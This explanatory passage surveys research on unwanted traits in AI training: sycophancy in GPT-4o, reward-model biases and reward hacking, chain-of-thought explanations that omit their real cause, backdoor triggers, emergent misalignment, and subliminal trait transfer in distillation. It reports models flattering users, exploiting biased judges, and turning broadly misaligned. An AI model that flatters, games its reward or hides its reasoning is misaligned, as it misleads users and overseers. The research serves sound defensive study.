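A year before the goblin report, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

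Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Some worried about a change in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy as a risk for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it. The tests OpenAI did run looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small number of users and compares their reactions. OpenAI had to choose between these results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update.

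The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so training the model to earn a thumbs-up probably made it more agreeable. The A/B test could not easily reveal this because it also relied partly on what users liked.

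General tests of ability may not reveal such a problem either. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models using scores from an AI judge to which they had added a bias, such as favoring certain words, and kept an unbiased judge for comparison. When a model learned to exploit the bias, the biased judge's scores kept rising while the unbiased judge's scores leveled off or fell. Yet some of the affected models lost very little on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. A developer who doesn't know about a bias has no unbiased judge to compare with.

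To roll back the update, OpenAI needed only an earlier version that behaved better, not an understanding of the cause. A rollback would have been much harder with the goblins, which increased over several generations of models. Going back far enough would have meant giving up other improvements.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the numbers looked good. A sycophancy test is an informed defense, so it could not have caught the goblins. Taking testers' vague impressions seriously can catch a wider range of problems. In both cases, people noticed something odd before any test detected it.

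### Finding preferences in the data

It would be better to find such tendencies before training on them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, describe a method that lists what raters favored in a set of preference data without anyone suggesting what to look for. It has three steps:

1. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features from which it can approximately reconstruct these differences. It selects only the strongest features for each pair, about four on average, which encourages each feature to stand for something a person can recognize.
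2. For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which it is strong and describes in words what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs. If its judgments don't match the feature significantly better than chance, the researchers discard the feature.
3. A statistical model estimates how each remaining feature affects the votes, allowing for the difference in length between the answers, because raters often favor longer ones.

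The last step uses this formula:

P(answer A wins) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the method estimates α, β and γ from the votes. A positive β means that raters tended to choose the answer with more of the feature. Only this estimation step uses the votes, so a curator can run the other two steps before paying raters and learn which preferences the data could reveal. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, for example, no number of votes will show whether people like politeness.

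Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some results for five of them. A change of −31 points for refusals means that an answer's predicted chance of winning was 31 percentage points lower when only it refused than when only the other answer did.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
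| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

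Users of LMArena, a public website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, voted against refusals, while the raters for HH-RLHF preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. People on LMArena and Reddit also favored jokes and an informal tone, which were disfavored in other datasets. Developers commonly mix several of these datasets, so they may be training a model on contradictory preferences without knowing it.

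The features seem to capture much, but not all, of what mattered to raters. They predicted votes with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model that offers no explanations. Some raters for Community Alignment had written down their reasons, and 60.4% of those reasons matched at least one feature active in the pair being rated, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

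### What the 37% safety gain measures

LMArena users voted against correct refusals as well as overcautious ones. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs of answers in which the refusal feature was strongest, and found that one answer had correctly refused a toxic request while the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

To correct this, the researchers swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs. They then trained a reward model on the data and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores the best of several answers highest. With the original votes, the model picked the best answer on 8.9% of the safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had evidently learned to favor unsafe answers. With 1,000 votes swapped, it picked the best answer on 46.2%. Its results in other areas,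 such as math and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

The paper's summary reports this as a safety gain of 37%. That figure is the difference in percentage points between the two scores, which measure how well a reward model recognizes safe answers. It doesn't mean that a chatbot gave 37% fewer harmful answers, since this experiment did not train a chatbot. Even the corrected reward model got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The result is still impressive because a curator could make the correction without collecting any new votes.

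The same votes also determine LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Swapping them in that ranking moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who trained a model on the original votes and checked it against the original ranking could have seen an improvement while the model became less safe.

This method probably would not have found the goblins. It uses only 32 features for a whole dataset, so a rare word is unlikely to get its own, and a single odd metaphor hardly changes the overall meaning of a long answer. The method also examines votes, whereas OpenAI traced its problem to a reward signal. A curator has to audit the reward itself to find that kind of problem.

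### Starting from a list of suspects

Many audits of reward models begin with biases that people have already named. One of the most thorough, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), tested for five: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to increase one of these while changing as little else as possible. The reward models and three people then chose between the two versions. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

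Some of this probably came from the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, the raters whose choices trained these models picked the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a preference so slight that a curator could easily dismiss it. But the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, so even a small imbalance in the data may become a strong bias after training.

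To correct a bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers from the training data and added the unwanted feature to the losing answer. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model that adding jargon, for example, doesn't make a worse answer better. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

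The two increases show that knowing a bias by name isn't always enough to correct it. The reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and they chose lists about as often, so penalizing either one moved the models further from human preferences. By contrast, chatbots that the researchers tested as judges chose sycophantic answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for people. A curator therefore needs to measure the direction and size of a bias in the particular model before correcting it.

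Lists also tend to repeat earlier lists. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style biases, chosen mainly because earlier work had found that models exploit them. *BiasReducer* (2026) can select the attributes that matter most for a new dataset, but only from a predefined set. The repetition matters because the lists leave biases out. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found new biases toward the styles of particular models and toward the order of the answers. They also found that the familiar problems of length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted.

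### Generating the suspects automatically

Other methods have a language model propose the biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) show a language model a set of scored answers and ask what the high-scoring ones have in common. They test each suggested feature by adding it to some answers and removing it from others, then keep the most promising features and ask for variations on them.

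Their strangest discovery was a bias that hardly anyone would have thought to check for. On questions about politics, Skywork-V2-8B, which was then at the top of a leading ranking of reward models, often gave a higher score to an answer with three spaces between words. The search began with an answer that happened to contain a typo, which prompted the suggestion that the reward model favored spelling mistakes. It favored neither misspellings nor repeated words, but the next variation, extra spacing, raised the score.

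A more worrying bias was in favor of invented details. When users asked about events that never happened, adding plausible false information raised the score by an average of 2.52. Reward models of this kind convert scores into predicted preferences with the formula

P(rater prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a difference of 2.52 amounts to a prediction that raters would choose the invented details about 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which served as the judge, chose them 15.6% of the time.

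Wang and colleagues also planted biases to see whether the language model would suggest them. It did best when the planted feature appeared in a fair share of the sampled answers but not all of them. A search like this might therefore have missed the goblins while they were still rare, unless somebody ran it with the Nerdy prompt or a variation happened to produce one.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a model specifically to make such suggestions. It reads a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question and proposes reasons for the difference. The researchers test each reason by adding the behavior to the low-scoring answer and removing it from the high-scoring one. Reasons that pass both tests become examples for further training. For one reward model, this training raised the share of reasons that passed from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o,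 but about half still failed.

The method used 50 pairs of answers to identify six suspected biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, including biases toward padding, polished language and repeating the user's own details. The researchers then retrained the reward model on pairs in which the losing answer had one of these features. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the biases.

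RewardExplainer also differs from list-based methods less than it seems to. It can suggest biases that nobody listed, but its early training included the altered answers from Bharadwaj and colleagues' work, which were made with a list. The researchers included them to help it recognize more kinds of bias.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

These methods all find preferences, but someone still has to decide which preferences are unwanted. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the majority vote of human raters as their standard. If people choose the flattering answer half the time, a reward model should too, so their own correction for sycophancy counts as a failure. A developer who wants less flattery than people choose might call the same result a success. The votes against refusals on LMArena would not count as a bias under the majority-vote standard. Movva and colleagues overruled those voters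 because they considered the preferred answers unsafe.

Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias if the reward model favors it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not, and they then remove anything that people wouldn't find undesirable. Some of the remaining biases are debatable. One is suggesting a mental health professional to users who want a conspiracy theory confirmed, if the topic is causing them distress. Another is giving users who want help with unethical behavior a short checklist for reporting that behavior to the platform or the police. Many people would call either of these good advice. The method would also miss any bias that Claude shares with the reward model.

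A preference for a feature and a preference against it can both count as biases. Movva and colleagues worry that the votes against uncertainty in HH-RLHF will make models overconfident. Among the six suspected biases that He and colleagues list is a preference for precise statements of uncertainty, which a reward model may score highly even when nothing supports the numbers. Both concerns are reasonable, and telling whether a caveat is justified requires reading the answer.

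A short description of a preference can also mislead. Raters in Community Alignment voted strongly against sustainability, and the examples suggest that they were rejecting environmental advice that had nothing to do with the question. A curator who read only the description might mistake this for hostility to environmentalism, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. The curator might then swap those votes and teach the model to bring up sustainability everywhere. But if the votes are left alone, a reward model could learn to mark down environmental advice where it is relevant.

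Some preferences are matters of taste. Raters for Community Alignment strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues suggest adapting models to each user's harmless preferences, like this one, but not to political ones, so that people don't end up in echo chambers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly says that one default personality can't suit everyone who uses ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time.

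OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, which gave the company a reason to overrule the users who had liked the April update. Guidelines would be unlikely to mention goblins in advance, and OpenAI thought a single goblin could be charming. It treated the number of goblins as the problem, and it published a command that removes the ban for Codex users who want them back.

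## Prompts that carry a bias unknowingly and prompts that name it on purpose

OpenAI could ban goblins in a prompt only because it had learned which words to ban. Prompts can also introduce a bias that their writer hasn't noticed, and worked examples can easily do this. Many prompts show the model a few questions with correct answers before the real question. Suppose a teacher writes five multiple-choice examples and happens to put the right answer first each time. The model may pick up the pattern and choose the first option for the real question too.

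A curator who knows exactly what is wrong with some training data can deliberately name the fault in the prompts so that the model doesn't learn it.

### Worked examples with an accidental pattern

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarizes the best-known experiment of this kind, which Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example multiple-choice questions whose correct answer always had the same letter, then asked the models to answer new questions and explain their reasoning. The models often chose the option with that letter and argued for it in detail even when it was wrong, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. A teacher checking those explanations for bias would have found nothing suspicious.

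Newer models reason at length before they answer, which could make such influences easier to see. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged a mark beside the correct answer more often than other models did, but rarely acknowledged that the correct answer had always come first. The researchers suggest that models tend to mention a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable. Their image tests fit this idea, since models often cited the background when sorting the Waterbirds images, but none acknowledged using gender to judge hair color in CelebA.

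The effect's strength probably depends on how hard the questions are. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) found that a position pattern changed 10% to 34% of answers to very difficult questions. For six of the seven reasoning models, a checker could detect the pattern's influence in only about 5% of those cases.

By contrast, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found almost no effect when they gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three examples in which the answer was always B. On 100 medical exam questions, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time when it was wrong. They could answer 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without any examples, so a pattern could help little, and three examples make a weak one. When the prompt explicitly stated that a wrong option was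 correct, however, they chose it 74% to 85% of the time. An incorrect answer key left in a template by mistake could therefore do far more harm than badly ordered examples.

A curator who thinks of answer position as a possible bias can remove it by shuffling the options. But the examples might also share a length, a topic or a type of person who is at fault, and the curator won't correct patterns they haven't thought of.

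### Searching for influences nobody named

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate part of this search. Their software shows a language model 30 typical inputs, such as job applications, and asks which details might sway a decision. For each suggestion, it rewrites many inputs in two versions, one that emphasizes the detail and one that removes or reduces it. It then compares the decisions:

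effect = (accepted only with the detail − accepted only without it) ÷ all inputs tested

Suppose a model approves 60 of 1,000 loan applications only when they mention a certain religion, and 23 others only when they don't. The effect is (60 − 23) ÷ 1,000, or 3.7 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues measured an effect of this size in Claude Sonnet 4, in favor of applicants from minority religions. The software discards a detail if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the decisions that changed, because the aim is to find influences that the model's explanations leave out.

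Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the search found gender and race biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand. It also found effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing that the earlier research had not covered. A person must still decide which of these are unfair. Because the method alters the application being judged, not the worked examples in the prompt, a curator would have to run the search with and without the examples to find out whether they cause a bias.

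### Inoculation prompting step by step

Deleting bad training examples doesn't work well if nearly every example combines something useful with something unwanted. Inoculation prompting keeps those examples and adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted part. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently and published it in the same month, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

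In Tan and colleagues' simplest example, a curator wants a model to write in capital letters, but the only training data are answers to math questions in capitalized Spanish. The procedure has three steps:

1. The curator puts "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and leaves the questions and answers unchanged.
2. The model trains on these examples as usual.
3. The curator removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

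After this training, GPT-4.1 almost never answered ordinary questions in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training answers were the same but the instruction was "You always capitalize your responses", the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never wrote in capitals.

The usual explanation is that training changes a model most when an example surprises it. A Spanish answer to an English question is surprising, so training makes Spanish more likely everywhere. If an instruction has already asked for Spanish, the model has much less to learn from that part of the answer. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this in terms of how much the instruction raises the probability of an answer:

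A = ln P(answer, given the question and the instruction) − ln P(answer, given the question alone)

In training based on rewards or preferences, the instruction in effect subtracts β × A from the reward for that answer, where β is a setting of the training method. If the instruction raises an answer's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, A is ln 500, or about 6.2. If an irrelevant instruction leaves the probability at 1 in 1,000, A is zero and the instruction removes none of the pressure to learn the trait.

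### Emergent misalignment as the main test

Researchers have tested inoculation mostly on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that these models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. A curator could know about every flaw in the code and still not expect the model to behave this way.

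In a second dataset, the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The code was the same, but models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The legitimate purpose evidently changed what the models learned from the code.

Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, one contained answers that cheated on their assigned tasks, and one expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and books, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three, but the models still learned the narrow behavior. For example, the model trained on insecure code continued to write it. A curator would need a different instruction to stop that as well.

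The useful instruction is hardest for a curator to anticipate with the third dataset, because a fondness for bad recorder music has no apparent connection to malice. Most people would probably realize they needed an instruction about malice only after training a model and seeing it misbehave.

### The instruction has to describe the trait

Tan and colleagues compared four instructions on the insecure code data. The instruction about a malicious assistant worked, and so did one stating that the model's code often has a subtle error. A placebo worded almost the same as the second, but with no mention of errors, did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. So the benefit doesn't come simply from using different prompts in training and in use.

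The description doesn't always have to be precise. In another test, half of 12,000 coding examples contained a secret trigger and insecure code, and the rest contained secure code. An instruction saying that the model behaved unusually when the user's prompt contained "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger. The curator had to suspect that there was a trigger, but did not need to know what it was or which examples contained it. Instructions that mentioned evil or unusual behavior but no trigger were much less effective.

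Wichers and colleagues found similar evidence in a task closer to the spurious features that mislead image classifiers. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. They reversed this link in the test data. Telling the model that reviews mentioning ambiance have higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading link. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead did much worse. A curator who knew that some category was misleading, but guessed the wrong one, would have gained little.

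They also tested whether a curator could choose a good instruction before training. They measured how strongly each candidate brought out the unwanted behavior in the original model, then how well it prevented the model from learning that behavior. The table gives the correlation between these two measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Training data | Unwanted behavior | Correlation |
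|---|---|---|
| Solutions to coding problems | Passing the visible test without solving the problem | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Scoring reviews higher if they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Math answers that praise a correct user | Agreeing with users who are wrong | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | 0.69 |

These correlations may somewhat overstate how dependable the method is, because they include some neutral and unrelated instructions and so partly measure the easy distinction between relevant and irrelevant ones. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

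Qwen 2 was an exception in the coding results. None of the instructions made the original model cheat, perhaps because it wasn't trained to follow instructions, but inoculation still reduced cheating after training. Surprise therefore may not fully explain why inoculation works, at least when researchers measure surprise by the original model's behavior.

Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that a curator must know the unwanted behavior before training. To compare instructions, the curator must also be able to measure that behavior. Inoculation is therefore a clear example of an informed defense, but it requires much less labor than group labels because one sentence can cover the whole dataset. In their experiments, adding that sentence to clean data did not significantly harm performance on the main tasks.

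### Traits that come back

Inoculated models can still show the trait, sometimes under prompts that don't ask for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers when its system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did so under that prompt.

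Another experiment used 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all requested a distinctive answer format. When users asked for that format, a model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs.

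But restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the Hitler persona back in many answers. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% between runs. A different inoculation prompt, about answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, worked much better, since only very similar prompts brought the persona back. A curator would have had trouble predicting this from the wording.

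*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In two Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that revived a trait tended to put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. A curator with access to the model's internals could use this measure to choose prompts for testing, but someone who can only read the prompts might not recognize the risky ones.

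Training a model on its own answers seems to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they later restored that instruction, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under similar harmless instructions.

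A curator who doesn't know what is wrong might prefer to dilute bad data with good data, which doesn't require naming a trait. But dilution can also hide the problem. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests, but 25% of the time when the system prompt asked for answers in a coding template. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked better, leaving a rate of 0.41% under the same template. Someone who tested only ordinary questions would not have found either model dangerous.

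Inoculation can also weaken wanted traits. In the Spanish example, asking for Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn capitalization less well, but this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that training on the text of the prompts as well as the answers more strongly suppresses traits that appear alongside the inoculated one.

Reinforcement learning adds a further risk because the model generates its own answers, and an instruction to cheat may encourage it to try cheating. But *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production training. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used the method in risky parts of training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

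### Variants that ask more of the curator

Most of the 2026 variants reduce these costs by using more information about the trait.

Stratified inoculation uses a small set of examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, pair these clean examples with varied prompts that don't request the unwanted trait, and put the inoculation instruction before every other example. The clean examples were 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. In six experiments with different models and traits, this reduced leakage and on average preserved more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation.

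Mistaking a bad example for a clean one increases leakage, but inoculating a clean example by mistake does little harm, so a cautious curator can leave every doubtful case out of the clean set. Even a 1% clean set reduced leakage with enough repetition. But like any clean reference sample, it may not help against a prejudice that the curator shares.

Inoculation adapters replace the instruction with training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and remove later. Riché and colleagues first train one adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter and keep it attached while they train a second one on the mixed data, then discard the first. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training pushes the second adapter less toward learning it.

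Adapters can work when no prompt brings out the trait. In one test, researchers wanted a model to learn French but not a cipher, and they trained it on French answers encoded with that cipher, which the model could not yet use. Inoculation prompting failed because asking for the cipher had no effect on a model that didn't know it. The adapters let the model learn French without reliably learning the cipher.

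Fewer prompts unexpectedly revived the trait with the simplest type of adapter, too. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters gave a better tradeoff between keeping wanted traits and suppressing unwanted ones than the other methods did, but the uncertainty was too large to tell by how much.

Neologism inoculation prompting uses an invented token instead of an English instruction. The developer trains the token's meaning on about a thousand matched pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without, then removes the token from the finished model so users can't bring the trait back by typing it. Related prompts may still be a problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies a similar idea at an earlier stage of training, where a prompt about quarantine raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51.

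| Method | What the curator must supply |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inoculation | A description of the unwanted trait |
| Stratified inoculation | A description and a small set of clean examples |
| Inoculation adapters | Examples that show only the unwanted trait |
| Neologism inoculation | About a thousand matched pairs of answers with and without the trait |

Adapters don't require a description in the prompt, but somebody must still know what to demonstrate. Once they know, the extra examples can be easy to produce. For one experiment, Riché and colleagues had a language model rewrite ordinary answers to make them badly misaligned. A curator who didn't know the trait could not have made that request.

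### Finding an unnamed trait during fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to remove a bias without naming it. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model twice. The first run is ordinary and lets the model learn the unwanted trait. GRASP then finds the strongest direction of weight change in each adapted part of the model. It discards the first result and trains again from the original model, removing the part of every update that lies along those directions.

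The method's central assumption is that the pretrained model gives a spurious trait a lower probability than the real task. The model has already been trained on a lot of code, so learning to write more of it requires moderate changes. But it gives a low probability to every piece of code coming from somebody hiding security flaws, so training on examples that share this intention should change the model strongly and in a consistent direction. The method also assumes that the task is varied enough for its own effects to spread over many directions. The impossibility theorem for image classifiers doesn't rule this approach out, because the pretrained model's probabilities provide information beyond the new dataset.

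With enough data, the researchers' guarantee about how closely GRASP finds the right direction becomes approximately

match ≥ 1 − 2 ÷ (s × √r)

where s is the strength of the spurious push relative to the task's average push, and r is roughly the number of separate directions over which the task spreads. A match of 1 is perfect. If s is 10 and r is 25, the match is at least 0.96. If s is 1 and r is 4, the formula guarantees nothing.

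They tested GRASP on insecure code, bad medical advice, and right-leaning Reddit posts about personal finance. The table shows the unwanted effect on answers to unrelated questions, excluding incoherent answers for the insecure code and bad medical advice.

| Training data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% |
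| Right-leaning finance posts | Right-leaning political answers | 47.3% | 39.7% |

With GRASP, the model kept most of what it learned from the first two datasets. On held-out coding prompts, it wrote vulnerable code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A version that found the direction from labeled answers suppressed misalignment at first, but 3.3% of answers were misaligned after a second pass through the data. Labels gave no advantage, at least in this test.

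The finance result is less impressive. Before any fine-tuning, 33.6% of the model's political answers leaned right, so GRASP removed a little more than half of the increase. GRASP also scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning for useful financial content, 0.99 against 0.77 out of 5. But the original model had scored 1.69, so a company that wanted better financial advice would have been better off not training on these posts.

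Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that seemed to fit their assumptions, and they did not compare GRASP with inoculation prompting. They say their guarantee fails when the link between trait and task is natural, meaning the pretrained model already predicts it. Their example is an assistant that writes insecure code while helping a teacher. They don't consider this a weakness, because such a case has no surprising trait to remove.

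GRASP could be weak against social stereotypes, which are common in pretraining text. If the delivery company fine-tuned a language model on its old applications, the model might already associate career gaps with weaker candidates from pretraining. The recruiters' prejudice would then cause little surprise, and GRASP could miss it. Even if GRASP found the right direction, it would only keep the model from learning more of the prejudice, without removing what the model had already learned.

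A surprising trait in the data can also be one the curator wants. For example, answers in capitalized Spanish have two unusual traits, and GRASP might remove either one, or some of both. The researchers suggest that a person inspect the directions GRASP finds and decide whether to remove them. With inoculation prompting, the curator makes that choice at the start by writing an instruction about either Spanish or capitals.

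## Traits passed from one model to another through unrelated data

Anyone who reads a set of capitalized Spanish answers can see both traits they might teach. But a model can also learn a trait that a curator could not find by reading every line of the training data. This is called subliminal learning, and it can happen when one model (the teacher) writes the training data for another (the student). Developers train models this way to make a small model behave like a larger one or to pass abilities on to a new version.

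### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and published their work in *Nature* in April 2026. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, describe the procedure and repeat it with new material. In the best-known version:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt saying that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
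2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Software discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

Cloud and colleagues' student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, according to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Traits also passed through computer code and worked solutions to math problems. A teacher model that the researchers had fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned passed on its misalignment through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that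 other language models examined the number lists and could not identify the hidden trait.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher then acquires its trait in one small training step. If the student takes one sufficiently small step toward matching the teacher's outputs, its weights move toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

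Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, give a version of the algebra. Let δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, and a training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

step = η × Jᵀ × J × δ

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. To find how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by δ, which gives η × |Jδ|². A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It fails to move closer only if the outputs reveal nothing about the teacher's change, in which case Jδ is zero.

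For example, suppose a model has only two weights, both starting at 0. Learning to love owls moves the teacher's weights to 0.2 and 0.1. The model's answer to an unrelated question is three times the first weight minus the second, so the teacher answers 0.5 and the student, which still has the starting weights, answers 0. With a learning rate η of 0.01, one training step moves the student's weights to 0.015 and −0.005. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the student is closer to the teacher overall (a distance of 0.213 instead of 0.224). A student that started with different weights could learn to give the same answer without moving closer to the teacher.

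The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore treats it as a local result, which doesn't guarantee that a student will keep approaching a teacher that has moved far from their shared starting point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network for reading handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained a teacher to read digits using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to copy only the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit during training, yet it read 55% of digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

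On 78% of steps, copying the spare outputs also pushed the student slightly toward reading digits. Each push was weak because the two directions of training were almost perpendicular, but the effect accumulated over training. When the researchers removed the push from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, and the student still copied the spare outputs just as well. This is an informed defense, because they needed labeled digits to calculate what to remove.

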